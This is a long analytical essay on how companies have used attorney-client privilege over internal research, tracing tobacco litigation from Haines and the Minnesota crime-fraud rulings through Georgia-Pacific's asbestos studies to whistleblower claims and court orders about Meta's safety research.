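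Sarokin ordered the companies to hand over the passages he had quoted from five documents, and six other documents that were not privileged. A new special master was to review the rest one at a time. The order was narrower than the news coverage suggested. The Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1992) reported that he had made the council's files available to Haines.

In September 1992 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court above Sarokin, vacated his ruling on procedural grounds, so the companies did not have to comply with it. By law Sarokin could overturn the magistrate judge only for a clear error, but he had relied on material from the *Cipollone* trial that the magistrate judge had never seen. The appeals court also removed him from the case. He had opened his opinion by writing that the tobacco industry "may be the king of concealment and disinformation", and the companies argued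 that he no longer appeared impartial.

The Third Circuit's decision made the exception harder to use. A judge may read disputed papers in private after a modest showing, but must let the company respond with evidence and argument before applying the exception. The court required "a more formal procedure" at that stage, according to a later opinion published by Tax Notes. This is fair to a company accused of fraud, but it raises the plaintiff's costs. In 1993, before any court had settled whether the 1,500 documents were privileged, the law firm representing Haines asked to withdraw, citing the financial drain of ten years of tobacco cases.

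A New York case followed a similar course. In March 1996, a federal magistrate judge ordered Liggett to disclose 123 special-projects documents to a couple named Sackman. Two months later, a district judge vacated the order so that the court could reconsider it (Boyle, 1997).

### A leak and a defection

By then the Brown & Williamson papers were public. Merrell Williams, the paralegal who had copied them, defied a Kentucky court's injunction by giving them to lawyers who were suing the company. Copies then reached Congress, the press, a university library and public court files. McDermott, the Reynolds lawyer whose article calls the tobacco rulings an assault on privilege, concedes that restoring the papers' secrecy was then impractical, if not impossible. He adds that plaintiffs' lawyers later gave Williams a paying job, co-signed his car loan and lent him money for a house.

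The leak made the papers public without any court finding an exception to the privilege, so it is a poor precedent for anyone who wants to obtain such papers lawfully. But it changed what later courts knew, because from 1994 plaintiffs could go to a library for the initial evidence of fraud that the crime-fraud exception requires.

Liggett then broke with the other tobacco companies and waived privilege over about 2,000 of its documents when it settled with Minnesota. Its controlling shareholder, Bennett LeBow, testified in the Minnesota trial that the company might pay nothing under its settlements with the states, according to the Associated Press. Liggett had promised them a quarter of its annual pre-tax income, but it had lost money in 1996. It sold about 1.5 percent of American cigarettes, and its debts exceeded its assets by about $150 million. A larger company would have had much more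 to lose by opening its files.

Liggett waived privilege over the documents, but the other companies claimed a joint-defence privilege over them. The court in Minnesota had to decide whether those companies could still keep the documents secret.

### The fight in Minnesota before privilege came up

Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued tobacco companies in August 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers. The companies first offered the documents they had already produced elsewhere. The plaintiffs refused and asked for the computer indexes that industry lawyers had made of millions of smoking and health documents.

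The lawyers had compiled these indexes for litigation, and Reynolds said that its own had cost $90 million, so the companies had a serious claim to work-product protection. Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick of the Ramsey County District Court let them withhold the parts that revealed a lawyer's opinions but ordered them to hand over facts such as each document's date, author, recipients and title. He calculated that without an index, five lawyers reading a page a minute for twelve hours a day would need nine years to get through nine million pages. The dispute lasted sixteen months and reached the U.S. Supreme Court, which declined to hear it. McDermott objects that the plaintiffs got for nothing what the companies had spent tens of millions of dollars to build.

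Philip Morris also held back documents that belonged to its foreign affiliates, including INBIFO, its laboratory in Cologne. A handwritten note from the files of Thomas Osdene, a former research director, listed steps such as shipping all documents to Cologne and sending important letters to his home, where he would "act on them and destroy". Osdene invoked his right against self-incrimination when the plaintiffs' lawyers asked him about the note. It is stronger evidence that someone at Philip Morris wanted papers out of reach than the company's purchase of the laboratory. In March 1997 Fitzpatrick ruled that the company had to search its affiliates' files, and called its failure to do so "an egregious attempt to hide information".

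American Tobacco never fully complied with an order to produce its research documents. Judge Fitzpatrick fined it and its successor, Brown & Williamson, and told the jury it could assume that the missing research would have hurt the companies' case.

### The crime-fraud finding

The companies' privilege logs gave the plaintiffs little information about the withheld documents. In 1955, a Reynolds scientist, Alan Rodgman, wrote a report titled "Lung Cancer - Smoking Studies". A typical log entry for his reports described a document that a company scientist had prepared at the legal department's request, to help it give advice on "a smoking and health issue". The reports' title pages did not mention lawyers. Ciresi and colleagues admit that the reports look fairly innocuous today, but Rodgman wrote them years before the U.S. surgeon general declared in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in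 men.

On 9 May 1997 Fitzpatrick found that the plaintiffs had made a prima facie case of crime or fraud, meaning that their evidence was enough unless the companies rebutted it. He cited the industry's assurances that it would not knowingly sell a dangerous product, its efforts to create doubt about the link between smoking and illness, and its use of lawyers and privilege claims to suppress scientific documents. He also relied on a manufacturer's duty under product law to keep up with the dangers of its product and warn its customers, whether or not anyone is suing. In his view the companies could not advertise research that helped them while claiming privilege for research that might lead to the opposite conclusion.

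Several other state and federal courts reached similar findings about the industry around this time, but each ordered the release of only a handful of documents. The Minnesota case differed mainly in how Fitzpatrick handled the volume of documents. He estimated that a special master who spent five minutes on each privileged document would need 12,500 hours, or more than six years of full-time work for one lawyer. The companies proposed starting with about twenty documents and deciding later how to proceed. Fitzpatrick decided instead to rule on whole categories after a special master had read samples from each. A federal court in Kansas had used a similar batch method in lawsuits over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device.

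The companies declined to suggest categories, so Fitzpatrick adopted the plaintiffs' list. It had twelve headings, one of them in three parts, which made fourteen groups. The special master, a lawyer named Mark Gehan, went through the list twice, reporting on Liggett's documents in September 1997 and on the other companies' in February 1998.

| Category of document | Liggett's documents | Other companies' documents |
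|---|---|---|
| 1. Found not privileged by other courts, or (second round) picked out by the plaintiffs | Release | Release |
| 2. No sign that a lawyer wrote or received it | Withhold | Withhold |
| 3. Scientific research on smoking and health | Release | Release |
| 4a. Industry committees of lawyers and research liaison | Withhold | Withhold |
| 4b. Special projects | Release | Release |
| 4c. Three named entities (3i, LRD and LS, Inc.) | Withhold | Withhold |
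| 5. Public statements on smoking and health | Release | Release |
| 6. Cigarette ingredients and design | Withhold | Withhold |
| 7. People under 18 | Release | Withhold |
| 8. Advertising and marketing | Withhold | Withhold |
| 9. Document destruction and discovery | Withhold | Withhold |
| 10. Government regulation and warning labels | Withhold | Withhold |
| 11. Environmental compliance and patents | Withhold | Withhold |
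| 12. Everything else | Withhold | Withhold |

Gehan found that the research papers in category 3 were not privileged in the first place, because they did not show a client asking for legal advice or a lawyer giving it. He applied the crime-fraud exception to the special projects, reasoning that if research directors had chosen and run the same safety studies, their papers would have been open to discovery, and that putting lawyers in their place should not change that. He left out the council's ordinary grants, which its scientific board had approved.

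Gehan required the plaintiffs to show that fraud was more likely than not, a stricter test than most courts apply. But he defined fraud broadly, counting a company's failure to do appropriate safety research, or to warn customers of bad results, as "criminal or fraudulent conduct". Many manufacturers accused of selling a dangerous product face that same accusation. If it is enough to defeat privilege, a company can lose its protection in a negligence dispute without anyone proving that it lied. The finding against the cigarette makers did not depend on this broad definition, since Gehan also had evidence of forty years of misleading public statements, but a later court could misuse that definition.

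Testimony by Frank Colby, the Reynolds scientist, shows how much depended on the question each court asked. In *Haines*, Pisano quoted Colby saying he wore "two hats", one for research and one for the legal department, and upheld the privilege. In Minnesota, Reynolds claimed more than 2,500 of Colby's reports as the work of a consultant to its lawyers. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked him under oath whether he had really analysed the scientific literature for the whole company, he answered that the work "was channeled through the lawyers". His answer supports the view that Reynolds would have wanted the analysis anyway.

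### The objections, and what the appeal courts decided

McDermott objects most strongly to the sampling. Gehan ruled on more than 200,000 documents after reading a small fraction. He did not say which of the sampled documents were unprivileged and which had lost their privilege through fraud, and he grouped ten defendants together, so one company's weak claims could lead him to reject another's good ones. Fitzpatrick acknowledged that the process would release some properly privileged documents, and he ordered the release of a few that he recognised as privileged.

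These are serious objections, and the plaintiffs' lawyers do not really answer the last one, but they do show that the companies had made it very difficult to review the documents one by one. When Gehan announced which documents he had randomly sampled, the companies promptly withdrew their privilege claims over many of them. He kept those documents in the sample because removing them would have made the remaining claims look stronger than they were. The companies could also have called witnesses. They called one in the Liggett hearings, to discuss two documents, and none in the second round, although they filed more than a thousand pages of argument and fifty boxes of material.

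The two accounts differ on what the number 834 refers to. McDermott writes that Gehan sampled 834 of the other companies' documents. Ciresi and colleagues write that Gehan recommended releasing 834 of about 2,000 Liggett documents. One account may have attached the number to the wrong set of documents, but McDermott's complaint would hold for any sample of roughly that size.

McDermott prefers the method of a later federal case, in which the judge allowed each side to challenge 500 privilege claims a month. At that rate, challenging every claim in the Minnesota case would have taken more than thirty years, so the plaintiffs would have had to pick the documents that mattered. They could have picked well only if the logs made clear what the documents were, and the usual entry for Rodgman's reports gave no indication that one of them was a 1955 review of lung cancer research.

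Fitzpatrick adopted Gehan's second report on 7 March 1998, during the trial. He found that the companies had repeatedly misused privilege claims and ordered the documents released, partly as a penalty. The Minnesota Court of Appeals refused to step in because the companies had waited ten months to challenge the category method and had not shown that the documents were clearly protected. The state supreme court also refused. It called line-by-line review "an impossibility" but said it was not deciding whether Fitzpatrick's procedure was proper. On 6 April the U.S. Supreme Court refused to delay the release, and the companies handed over about 39,000 documents. They settled the lawsuit a month later.

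No appeal court approved the category method on its merits. Many of the 39,000 documents were released as a penalty or because they had never been privileged, so they can't all be cited as proof of fraud.

The documents became public almost at once. Thomas Bliley, who chaired the House Committee on Commerce, had demanded them from the companies under threat of contempt proceedings, and he put most of them on the internet. Other plaintiffs then argued that the companies had given up their privilege by complying. McDermott lists nine rulings that rejected this argument and four that accepted it. One of the four came in October 2000 in *Haines*, the case in which Sarokin had tried to open the special-projects files eight years earlier. McDermott complains that in such litigation a single loss on privilege can undo all of a company's wins.

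### The racketeering judgment and the Foyle memorandum

The Minnesota findings were made to settle a dispute over documents, and the case ended before a verdict. In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler issued a final ruling on the industry's conduct in the U.S. government's civil racketeering case, *United States v. Philip Morris USA*. After a trial of about nine months without a jury, she found that the major cigarette companies had defrauded the public for decades. She also found that their lawyers had told scientists what research to do and not to do, vetted their papers, devised policies for destroying documents, and protected themselves with baseless claims of privilege. A federal appeals court upheld most of her judgment in 2009.

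Kessler's finding is the strongest by a court against the tobacco lawyers because she made it after hearing both sides' evidence at a full trial. But she was judging a pattern of conduct, and her finding did not remove privilege from every document the companies still withheld.

In the same lawsuit, the government and BAT fought at length over a memo that a British lawyer, Andrew Foyle, wrote to BAT in 1990 about its document retention policy, the rules on which papers a company keeps and for how long. The government, BAT's opponent in the case, alleged that the memo would reveal steps to destroy or suppress research on smoking and health, or to shield it from discovery. BAT claimed attorney-client privilege. PR Watch's *Foyled Again, by Big Tobacco* reported that the district court had ordered BAT to release the memo at least three times, and that the company's challenges would delay any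 release until after the trial. A company can benefit from a privilege claim that it eventually loses, if the appeals last longer than the case.

### What the tobacco companies still withhold

The tobacco companies' 1998 settlement with the states and the 2006 judgment require them to post the documents they produce in litigation on public websites. They may leave out documents they claim as privileged, but must list them. The UCSF Industry Documents Library copies these entries into its archive and marks them with a lock, which means readers can see the entry but cannot open the document. Sometimes an unrestricted copy turns up elsewhere in the archive. When a company drops its claim, the library changes the label to "formerly privileged".

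The library's guide to these records does not give the total number of documents withheld, but the Minnesota numbers allow a rough estimate for April 1998. The companies had claimed privilege for about 230,000 documents and had just released 39,000, which leaves about 190,000, or more than four in five, before subtracting the claims they had already withdrawn. The withheld groups included the papers on document destruction and those that showed no sign of a lawyer's involvement. Lawyers may have had good grounds for many of these claims, but nobody outside the companies can check.

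Courts could not recover information that companies had never put on paper, or studies they had decided not to do. Multinational Monitor's *Meet the Tobacco Papers* quotes a 1984 newsletter in which Reynolds gave employees tips on writing memos. Reynolds warned them that marking a memo "destroy after reading" would only show a plaintiff's lawyer that he had found the smoking gun. Notes from a Reynolds meeting record the concern that if the company studied whether smokers believed the warning on cigarette packets, the government could obtain the study and use it to argue for a stronger warning.

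### Georgia-Pacific's published studies

Georgia-Pacific, an American maker of building products, wanted its counsel-directed research published. Until 1977 it sold a joint compound, the paste that covers the seams between wall panels, that contained chrysotile asbestos. Workers who developed cancer sued. In 2005 the company began commissioning studies to help defend these lawsuits, and it had its director of toxicology, Stewart Holm, work on this under the direction of its in-house lawyers. The studies appeared in scientific journals and tended to cast doubt on whether chrysotile in such products caused cancer.

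Holm co-authored most of the articles. He and a company lawyer discussed the manuscripts of two others with the researchers and suggested changes. The articles acknowledged Georgia-Pacific's funding but did not disclose that its lawyers had reviewed the drafts. When plaintiffs in New York asked for the internal communications about the studies, the company claimed privilege and work-product protection.

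In June 2013 a New York appeals court, the Appellate Division's First Department, unanimously upheld an order that the company submit those communications to the trial court for in camera review. The judges found enough reason to suspect that the communications could have furthered a fraud, which was all the plaintiffs had to show at that stage. They also objected to the company publishing favourable conclusions in the scientific literature while withholding the raw data its opponents needed to test them.

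The appellate court left it to the trial court to decide, after reading the documents, whether the studies were wrong, whether anyone had committed fraud, and whether any particular message had lost its protection. Commentators sometimes overstate the ruling, describing it as a finding that Georgia-Pacific committed fraud or an order to give the plaintiffs everything.

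## What employees say Meta changed after the 2021 leaks

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published stories based on thousands of internal documents that Frances Haugen, who worked on safety at Facebook, had taken with her when she quit. In one of the company's studies, 32 percent of teenage girls reported that Instagram deepened their unhappiness at times when they already disliked how they looked.

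### The executives' emails of September 2021

On 15 September, the day after the story about teenage girls, Mark Zuckerberg emailed senior executives to ask whether the company should change its approach to research on social issues. The subject line ended with the words "privileged and confidential", but New Mexico's attorney general later obtained the exchange in discovery, and it became public in early 2026.

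Zuckerberg thought that rival companies drew less criticism because they did less to look for harms on their platforms. According to *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, Digitpatrox's repost of a Verge article, he wrote that Apple did not seem to study such harms and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". He suspected YouTube of ignoring problems to avoid attention. He also thought his company deserved praise for studying the problems on its platforms, and complained that leaks made the work harder.

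Reporters have described the email more strongly than these quotations support. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* presents it as a suggestion to do less, although Zuckerberg only wondered whether to "change our approach". Hughes and Swift (2026) write in *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* that he asked whether to stop studying harm to users' mental health. They were reporting on documents released in June 2026, which may go further than the passages The Verge quoted.

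At least two executives wanted the research to continue. Javier Olivan, a vice president, called it "the responsible thing to do", but suggested limiting it to problems that showed a clear correlation with use of the company's products. David Ginsberg, another vice president, largely agreed. Olivan's limit is hard to apply because a company often cannot know whether there is a correlation until it has done the research.

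A few days later Guy Rosen, who led the company's work against abuse, set out several options. The mildest was to bring together the teams that studied highly sensitive topics, so that the company could better control access to their work. The most extreme was to disband those teams and hire outsiders when necessary. The executives chose to bring the teams together. They planned to announce this after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified to Congress, but Mosseri objected that the news would leak and make it look "like I was hiding something". The company announced the change before he testified.

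The Star's *Meta reorganises research department amid scrutiny over findings* (2021) reports that the change affected about 50 researchers, some of whom had worked within Instagram or WhatsApp. They studied topics such as health, politics, misinformation and account safety. ETCentric's *Meta Reorganizes Research Team and Deploys ‘Few-Shot’ AI* (2021) reports that Pratiti Raychoudhury, who took charge of the new group, gave collaboration as the reason. The company may well have wanted better collaboration, but Rosen's options are documentary evidence that it also wanted tighter control over who saw the research.

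### Who could read what, from October 2021

In October 2021 the company told employees in a memo that it would restrict who could view internal discussions about topics such as platform safety and election integrity. It confirmed the memo to reporters, according to Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups*. The Independent reported that an engineering director told staff that leaks about this work were "often taken out of context". The company also limited research discussions on topics such as mental health and radicalisation to the people directly involved, which Fox Business' *Facebook’s pushback* describes as a measure against further leaks.

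Until the 2021 leaks, employees could read widely on Workplace, the company's internal version of Facebook. Heath (2021), in *Meta goes into lockdown*, reports that Meta then made the Integrity division's groups private. The division dealt with abuse and misinformation and had just over 6,000 staff. A system called the Integrity Umbrella kept a list of the division's employees and people in related departments. Anyone on the list could join the groups automatically, and everyone else had to request access through a form.

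Several employees pointed out that the restriction would not have stopped Haugen, who belonged to the division when she collected the documents. It mostly kept out engineers and product staff elsewhere in the company. One senior engineer, who had worked inside and outside the division, warned that the rest of the company already understood safety problems poorly and that closed groups would make this worse. Matt Perault, a former policy director, thought the restriction was prudent but expected it to harm decisions.

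Andrew Bosworth, whom Meta had recently promoted to chief technology officer, defended the change in a post on 20 October. He argued that employees in such a large company rarely benefited from stumbling on information, and that those who needed more could ask for it. The engineering director had given leaks as the reason for the change, but Bosworth said in the comments that it was not a response to a specific leak.

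By November, senior leaders were asking for a second review of some Integrity research before researchers could share it, even in private groups. Some researchers learned that more managers would have to approve projects before they began. Ten of the 70 talks at an internal research summit went through a second review, and the legal and communications department removed two other talks, including one on how researchers can cope when their employer gets constant bad press.

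Heath based this account on conversations with current and former employees and on internal posts, some of which he quotes. Meta confirmed that it was changing how it shared information but said it remained committed to openness. Some of the new instructions were good scientific practice, whatever the motive. For example, managers told researchers to separate what their data could support from their own opinions.

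### Six researchers go to Congress

On 14 May 2025, four former Meta researchers and two who still worked there gave Congress written declarations about what lawyers did to individual studies, along with internal documents. The 2021 reports contain little on this subject. The Washington Post reported the researchers' claims on 8 September, and the next day two of the former employees, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee. Sattizahn, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024. Savage led research on young people's safety in virtual reality (VR) and describes her four years at the company in *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025).

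A week later, ten U.S. senators (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg. Their footnotes show which claims rest on internal documents and which on the researchers' own declarations. Two documents support the claim that Meta had a "Social Issues Protocol", which required extra advance review for research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders, bullying and human trafficking.

Another internal document, a Q&A for staff, said the company now had to weigh its "culture of openness" against the risks of "conducting and sharing research on sensitive topics". The Post quoted it, as did Savage in her written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*. Meta told the newspaper that the changes were meant to make research accurate and useful for product decisions. That fits a rule requiring better evidence, but it less clearly explains why the document described "conducting" research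 as a risk.

Most of the evidence about how lawyers used these rules comes from first-hand recollections. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) says that researchers on safety, integrity and youth each had an assigned "legal partner". In later written answers, Sattizahn (2025) added that, with rare exceptions, lawyers reviewed every report he published after the leaks and edited its results, and that they told him who could see the findings. Savage lists similar experiences, including edits to survey questions and interview guides. She says Instagram researchers told her the same thing happened to them, which is hearsay, but she also says she saw it happen more than once.

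### Advice to involve lawyers or write more vaguely

At the hearing, Senator Ashley Moody described two ways Meta had proposed for researchers to limit the risk of sensitive work. They could involve lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would protect their communications from "adverse parties", or they could describe their findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal" and "non-compliant". Both witnesses agreed with her, according to Rev's transcript, *Meta Whistleblower Hearing*. Moody was quoting a report she did not identify. Her quotations suggest that the advice existed in writing, but the witnesses' one-word answers don't show who gave it or in what context.

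The advice to involve lawyers would have given less protection than it seems to, because copying a lawyer on an ordinary product study does not make the study privileged. Vaguer wording does not make it privileged either, but it does make a report weaker evidence if the other side obtains it, which is what David Hardy wanted from BAT's scientists in 1970.

Sattizahn said his legal partners told him dozens of times that some data was too risky to have, because an outside audit would then discover that Meta knew about the harm. This is his memory of private conversations. If his account is accurate, it is the most direct statement of motive in the testimony, and the legal partners were doing much more than correcting loose language.

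Sattizahn also said that lawyers consistently required outside vendors to collect the data, so that anything "too sensitive" could disappear at that stage. Companies hire research vendors for many ordinary reasons, and his explanation again relies on his memory of what lawyers said. If he is right, the arrangement resembles the one J. Kendrick Wells made at Brown & Williamson, when he asked its scientists to stop requesting full reports from BAT's laboratories.

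### Questions that researchers could not ask

Savage and Sattizahn say that Meta barred researchers from asking teenagers survey questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or how they saw their bodies. The senators cite only the two researchers' declarations for this. In her written answers, Savage says that lawyers also stopped her from investigating the kinds of harm children encountered in virtual reality. She used public app reviews instead, in which users complained of sexual abuse and of adults seeking out children.

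In a 2023 written exchange, a Meta lawyer advised a researcher to avoid collecting data showing that children used the company's VR devices, "due to regulatory concerns". Meta said the lawyer was helping the researcher keep to his study's approved purpose, which did not include collecting information about users under 13.

The phrase "regulatory concerns" in the message could support either side. American law restricts the collection of young children's data without a parent's consent, so a lawyer had a legitimate reason to be careful. But Savage testified that if Meta acknowledged that users were underage, it would have to remove them. That would also give Meta a reason not to find out.

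Savage's best example of a stopped study is Project Horton, which would have examined better ways to establish users' ages. She testified that the chief technology officer approved it, that it had a budget of more than $1 million, and that Meta then cancelled it without explanation. Meta agrees that the project did not go ahead, but said research leaders dropped it because the company was already developing parental controls and a system that asked users to confirm their date of birth. Savage replied that the parental controls were already public when Meta approved Horton, and that a child can easily enter a false date.

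Savage's reply makes Meta's explanation less convincing, but it doesn't establish who cancelled the study. When Senator Klobuchar asked who could have overruled the chief technology officer, Savage said that to her knowledge only Zuckerberg could. She inferred this from his rank and did not claim to have seen him do it.

Meta still allowed some research on harm. In January 2023 Sattizahn launched a survey in which nearly half of VR users reported some harm and about one in ten reported severe harm, such as racism or sexual misconduct. He also described a survey that found emotional and psychological harm to women. After its release, he said, lawyers told him it would never run again unless he removed the questions about that harm. In another case a lawyer reviewed a finished report with him and told him to remove particular slides. Researchers had to delete the underlying data within 90 days,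 so there could soon be no record of a finding cut from the report.

### The recording in Germany

The most serious allegation concerns an interview at a family's home in Germany, where Meta was about to resume selling its headsets in late 2022. Sattizahn testified that a boy there described how strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was about eight or nine, and asked him for nude photographs. He said Meta tried to cut the questioning short, but the boys' mother wanted her son to go on. Afterwards, the researchers were told to delete their notes and recordings.

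This is first-hand testimony about the instruction, but accounts differ on who gave the order. PBS's *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2025), summarising the Post, attributes it to Sattizahn's supervisor and adds that the final report left out the boy's specific allegations. At the hearing, Senator Blumenthal blamed monitors from the legal department. The ten senators' letter supports its claim about destroyed data with a single footnote citing documents and declarations on several subjects, so it's unclear whether any document records the order.

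Meta neither confirmed nor disputed the events. It said any such deletion would have been meant to comply with American and European privacy law, which requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verifiable consent. Savage replied that the law did not apply, because the researchers had not interviewed the younger boy or collected identifying details such as an address, and that the mother had consented anyway.

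Savage's view of the law is probably too narrow, because European privacy rules cover information about an identifiable person even when somebody else supplies it. Her point about consent is stronger, although it depends on what the mother had agreed to. Privacy is a better explanation for the missing recording than for the missing allegation, since a report could have said, without naming anyone, that a parent and an older brother described an adult soliciting a young child.

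### Meta's defence of its research

Meta spokeswoman Dani Lever told the Post that the researchers had "stitched together" a false narrative from a few examples. She said Meta had no blanket ban on research about children under 13 and had used research to develop protections for young users. In August 2026 a Meta analyst testified in Tennessee that leaked research gets misrepresented, a complaint the company had also made about Haugen's documents.

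The complaint has some basis. Six alarmed employees chose what to give Congress, and the press did overstate Zuckerberg's email. Sattizahn may also resent Meta, which fired him in 2024, about six months after he complained internally that it was breaking children's privacy law. Resentment is a less likely motive for the two researchers who still worked there in May 2025, since they were risking their jobs. Meta could also correct any selective quotation by releasing the rest of the material. The ten senators gave it until 15 October 2025 to provide all its research on harm to young people and every application under the Social Issues Protocol that involved minors.

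Another spokesman, Andy Stone, said that Meta had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in its virtual reality division since 2022. Savage objected that approval doesn't mean a study took place, as Project Horton showed, and that the total doesn't show who took part, what researchers could ask or what lawyers removed. Sattizahn had told senators that Meta did some research to create a paper trail. The total is evidence against the claim that Meta refused to study harm at all, but Savage, whose complaint was specifically about children, says she never made that claim.

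Meta also defended its lawyers' role as ordinary. The company said they had long worked with research teams and that there was nothing controversial about explaining attorney-client privilege to researchers. It denied that lawyers could approve or reject a study, saying that research leaders made those decisions and that lawyers offered suggestions but never edited results.

Savage called this "wholly untrue". They may disagree partly about what counts as editing. In the example Sattizahn described most fully, the lawyer told him what to delete and he made the changes, which Meta could call advice. The important question is then whether he could refuse. He says that lawyers warned him of "negative outcomes" if he did not follow their advice, and that one lawyer told researchers, "You wouldn't want to have to testify publicly". Sattizahn understood that remark as a threat, though a lawyer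 might say it only to explain the risk of a lawsuit. His manager once told him that he might well be right but should follow the lawyers' advice anyway. Savage also remembers research managers repeatedly telling her team to defer to the lawyers.

If these memories are accurate, Meta's research leaders may have kept the formal power to decide but used it to enforce what the lawyers wanted. Successive drafts of the reports and the comments on them would show how often this happened. Meta has claimed privilege over some material of this kind, and courts have disagreed about whether four of the documents are privileged.

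### The dismissals of 2026

The two researchers who still worked at Meta when they went to Congress have since lost their jobs. On 22 July 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Zuckerberg and three other executives about them. He attached a letter from lawyers for Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, who had made their disclosures under the names "Charlie" and "Delta" (Grassley, 2026). DeFriez received the 2023 message about regulatory concerns.

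Meta told DeFriez on 13 January 2026 that it was ending his job, and dismissed Sevedge on 20 May. The company cited a reorganisation. The men's lawyers say that both had excellent reviews and that each, as far as he knew, was the only person on his team to lose his job. They also say that Meta had tried to learn the men's identities. In November 2025 it asked Sattizahn questions that a court allowed him not to answer, and it raised the matter again when it cross-examined him in New Mexico's lawsuit in February 2026.

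The lawyers think Meta could have identified the men without him, from its records of which employees had opened particular files. At least one document given to the committee also carried a watermark unique to an employee. If the lawyers are right, a system that helps Meta limit access to research can also help it find whoever disclosed that research. The same records can help Meta's opponents, who have already won an order for some of its viewer data.

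The case for retaliation is circumstantial, and part of it is hearsay. After the Post's article appeared in September 2025, DeFriez shared it on an internal platform, and the human resources department deleted his post. His manager then told him that the department had been monitoring him for seven months because of his complaints about internal censorship. The monitoring would have begun in about February or March, before the disclosure to Congress in May, so it cannot have started in response to that disclosure. It could still have been punishment for raising concerns inside the company.

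Grassley described the allegations without claiming to have established retaliation, invited Meta to say if it disagreed, and asked for answers by 5 August. The dismissals may discourage other researchers from going to Congress, whatever Meta's reasons for them.

### Research that nobody proposed

People know about Project Horton because Savage proposed it and Meta approved it before cancelling it. A researcher who expects a refusal may never write the proposal. Sattizahn testified that colleagues who shared his concerns either left or stopped raising them because they feared for their jobs. Some of them presumably also stopped suggesting studies. Those studies would leave no rejected application or edited report, so even a complete answer to the senators' request would miss them.

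The witnesses know more about virtual reality than about the rest of Meta, because both spent most of the period after the leaks in that division. Sattizahn worked on Facebook Marketplace until early 2022. Savage's Instagram colleagues complained of similar treatment, and a Facebook researcher once showed her a long document about bullying and asked her not to tell anyone. These accounts suggest that the problem extended beyond virtual reality, but they don't show how common it was.

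Even if the number of proposals fell, lawyers may not have been the cause. Sattizahn said that safety teams lacked money and staff throughout his six years at Meta, three of which came before the leaks. For a time he was the only integrity researcher for all of Meta's virtual reality software, and one person can propose only a limited number of studies. Meta's count of almost 180 begins in 2022, so it does not show how many there were before Haugen left.

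## How courts ruled on Meta's lawyers and its research

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law, and Meta began handing over internal documents in January 2024. Four of those documents recorded what lawyers had told Meta's researchers to do with studies of teenagers. The District's lawyers pointed them out to Meta between March and August 2025. Meta then clawed them back, claiming attorney-client privilege and work-product protection.

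The D.C. Superior Court, a local court that some reports wrongly call federal, ordered Meta to hand over records of its lawyers' advice about its research. Two California courts, one federal and one state, let Meta keep the legal advice secret.

### What the four documents contain

All four are messages that researchers wrote to each other between 12 November 2022 and 7 July 2023, so the lawyers' advice appears in them second-hand. Three concern MYST, a Meta study of teenagers' mental health. Judge Yvonne Williams summarised all four in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. Peter Kang, the magistrate judge who handles discovery disputes in the federal litigation, examined each one, and Berman quotes his order at length.

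| Document | Judge Williams's description | Judge Kang's findings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Researchers pass on advice to remove parts of research showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use it | The advice concerned possible changes to the proposal for MYST, which the researchers did not make in the end |
| 3 | Researchers discuss lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, because of the risk in lawsuits | The lawyers discussed a redesign of MYST, but the disputed messages do not mention changing any evidence |
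| 4 | Researchers recount legal advice about a presentation for executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content | The lawyers suggested several edits to the slides, and the slides changed |

Williams and Kang described Documents 1 and 2 somewhat differently. Williams wrote about removing portions of research, while Kang wrote about a study proposal, which normally comes before any results. The lawyers may have objected to a passage about what Meta already knew from earlier work. Removing that passage would be different from deleting a finding, but it would still matter to a plaintiff because these lawsuits depend partly on what Meta knew.

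### Why the D.C. court applied the crime-fraud exception

The District argued that Meta had lost the privilege by describing the documents inadequately in its privilege log. Williams agreed that the log was insufficient. She was also "perplexed" by Meta's claim that an agreement about logs in the federal litigation excused it from the District's rules. But she had read the documents in camera, and both sides treated them as containing legal advice, so she assumed they were privileged and rejected the District's argument.

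Williams also rejected the District's argument that Meta had waived the privilege. The District pointed to an October 2021 interview in which Meta's president of global affairs denied that the company commissioned research and then brushed it under the carpet. Williams found that he had revealed no legal advice and had not spoken to gain an advantage in litigation. The District also said that some of the researchers in the documents had contradicted their own messages when Meta's opponents questioned them under oath. Williams answered that they had described lawyers' involvement only in general terms, without disclosing any particular advice. Under this reasoning, a company can let its researchers testify that lawyers did not interfere with their work while it withholds the messages that might prove them wrong.

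On 23 October 2025 Williams nevertheless ordered Meta to produce the documents, because she thought the crime-fraud exception applied. She relied heavily on the timing, since the federal litigation over teenagers' mental health had begun by 6 October 2022, about five weeks before the earliest of the four documents. Meta did not dispute the content of the messages, in which its lawyers told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research. Williams concluded that the lawyers gave this advice to reduce Meta's liability in a case already under way. In the District, the exception also covers other serious misconduct, so she did not need to find a crime or a fraud in the ordinary sense.

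Williams found only probable cause. In a footnote, she wrote that whether Meta had in fact acted on its lawyers' advice to commit a crime, fraud or misconduct was not a question before her. Her order therefore does not establish that Meta or its lawyers defrauded anyone. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, Meta's spokesperson called the messages "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said no research findings had been deleted or destroyed.

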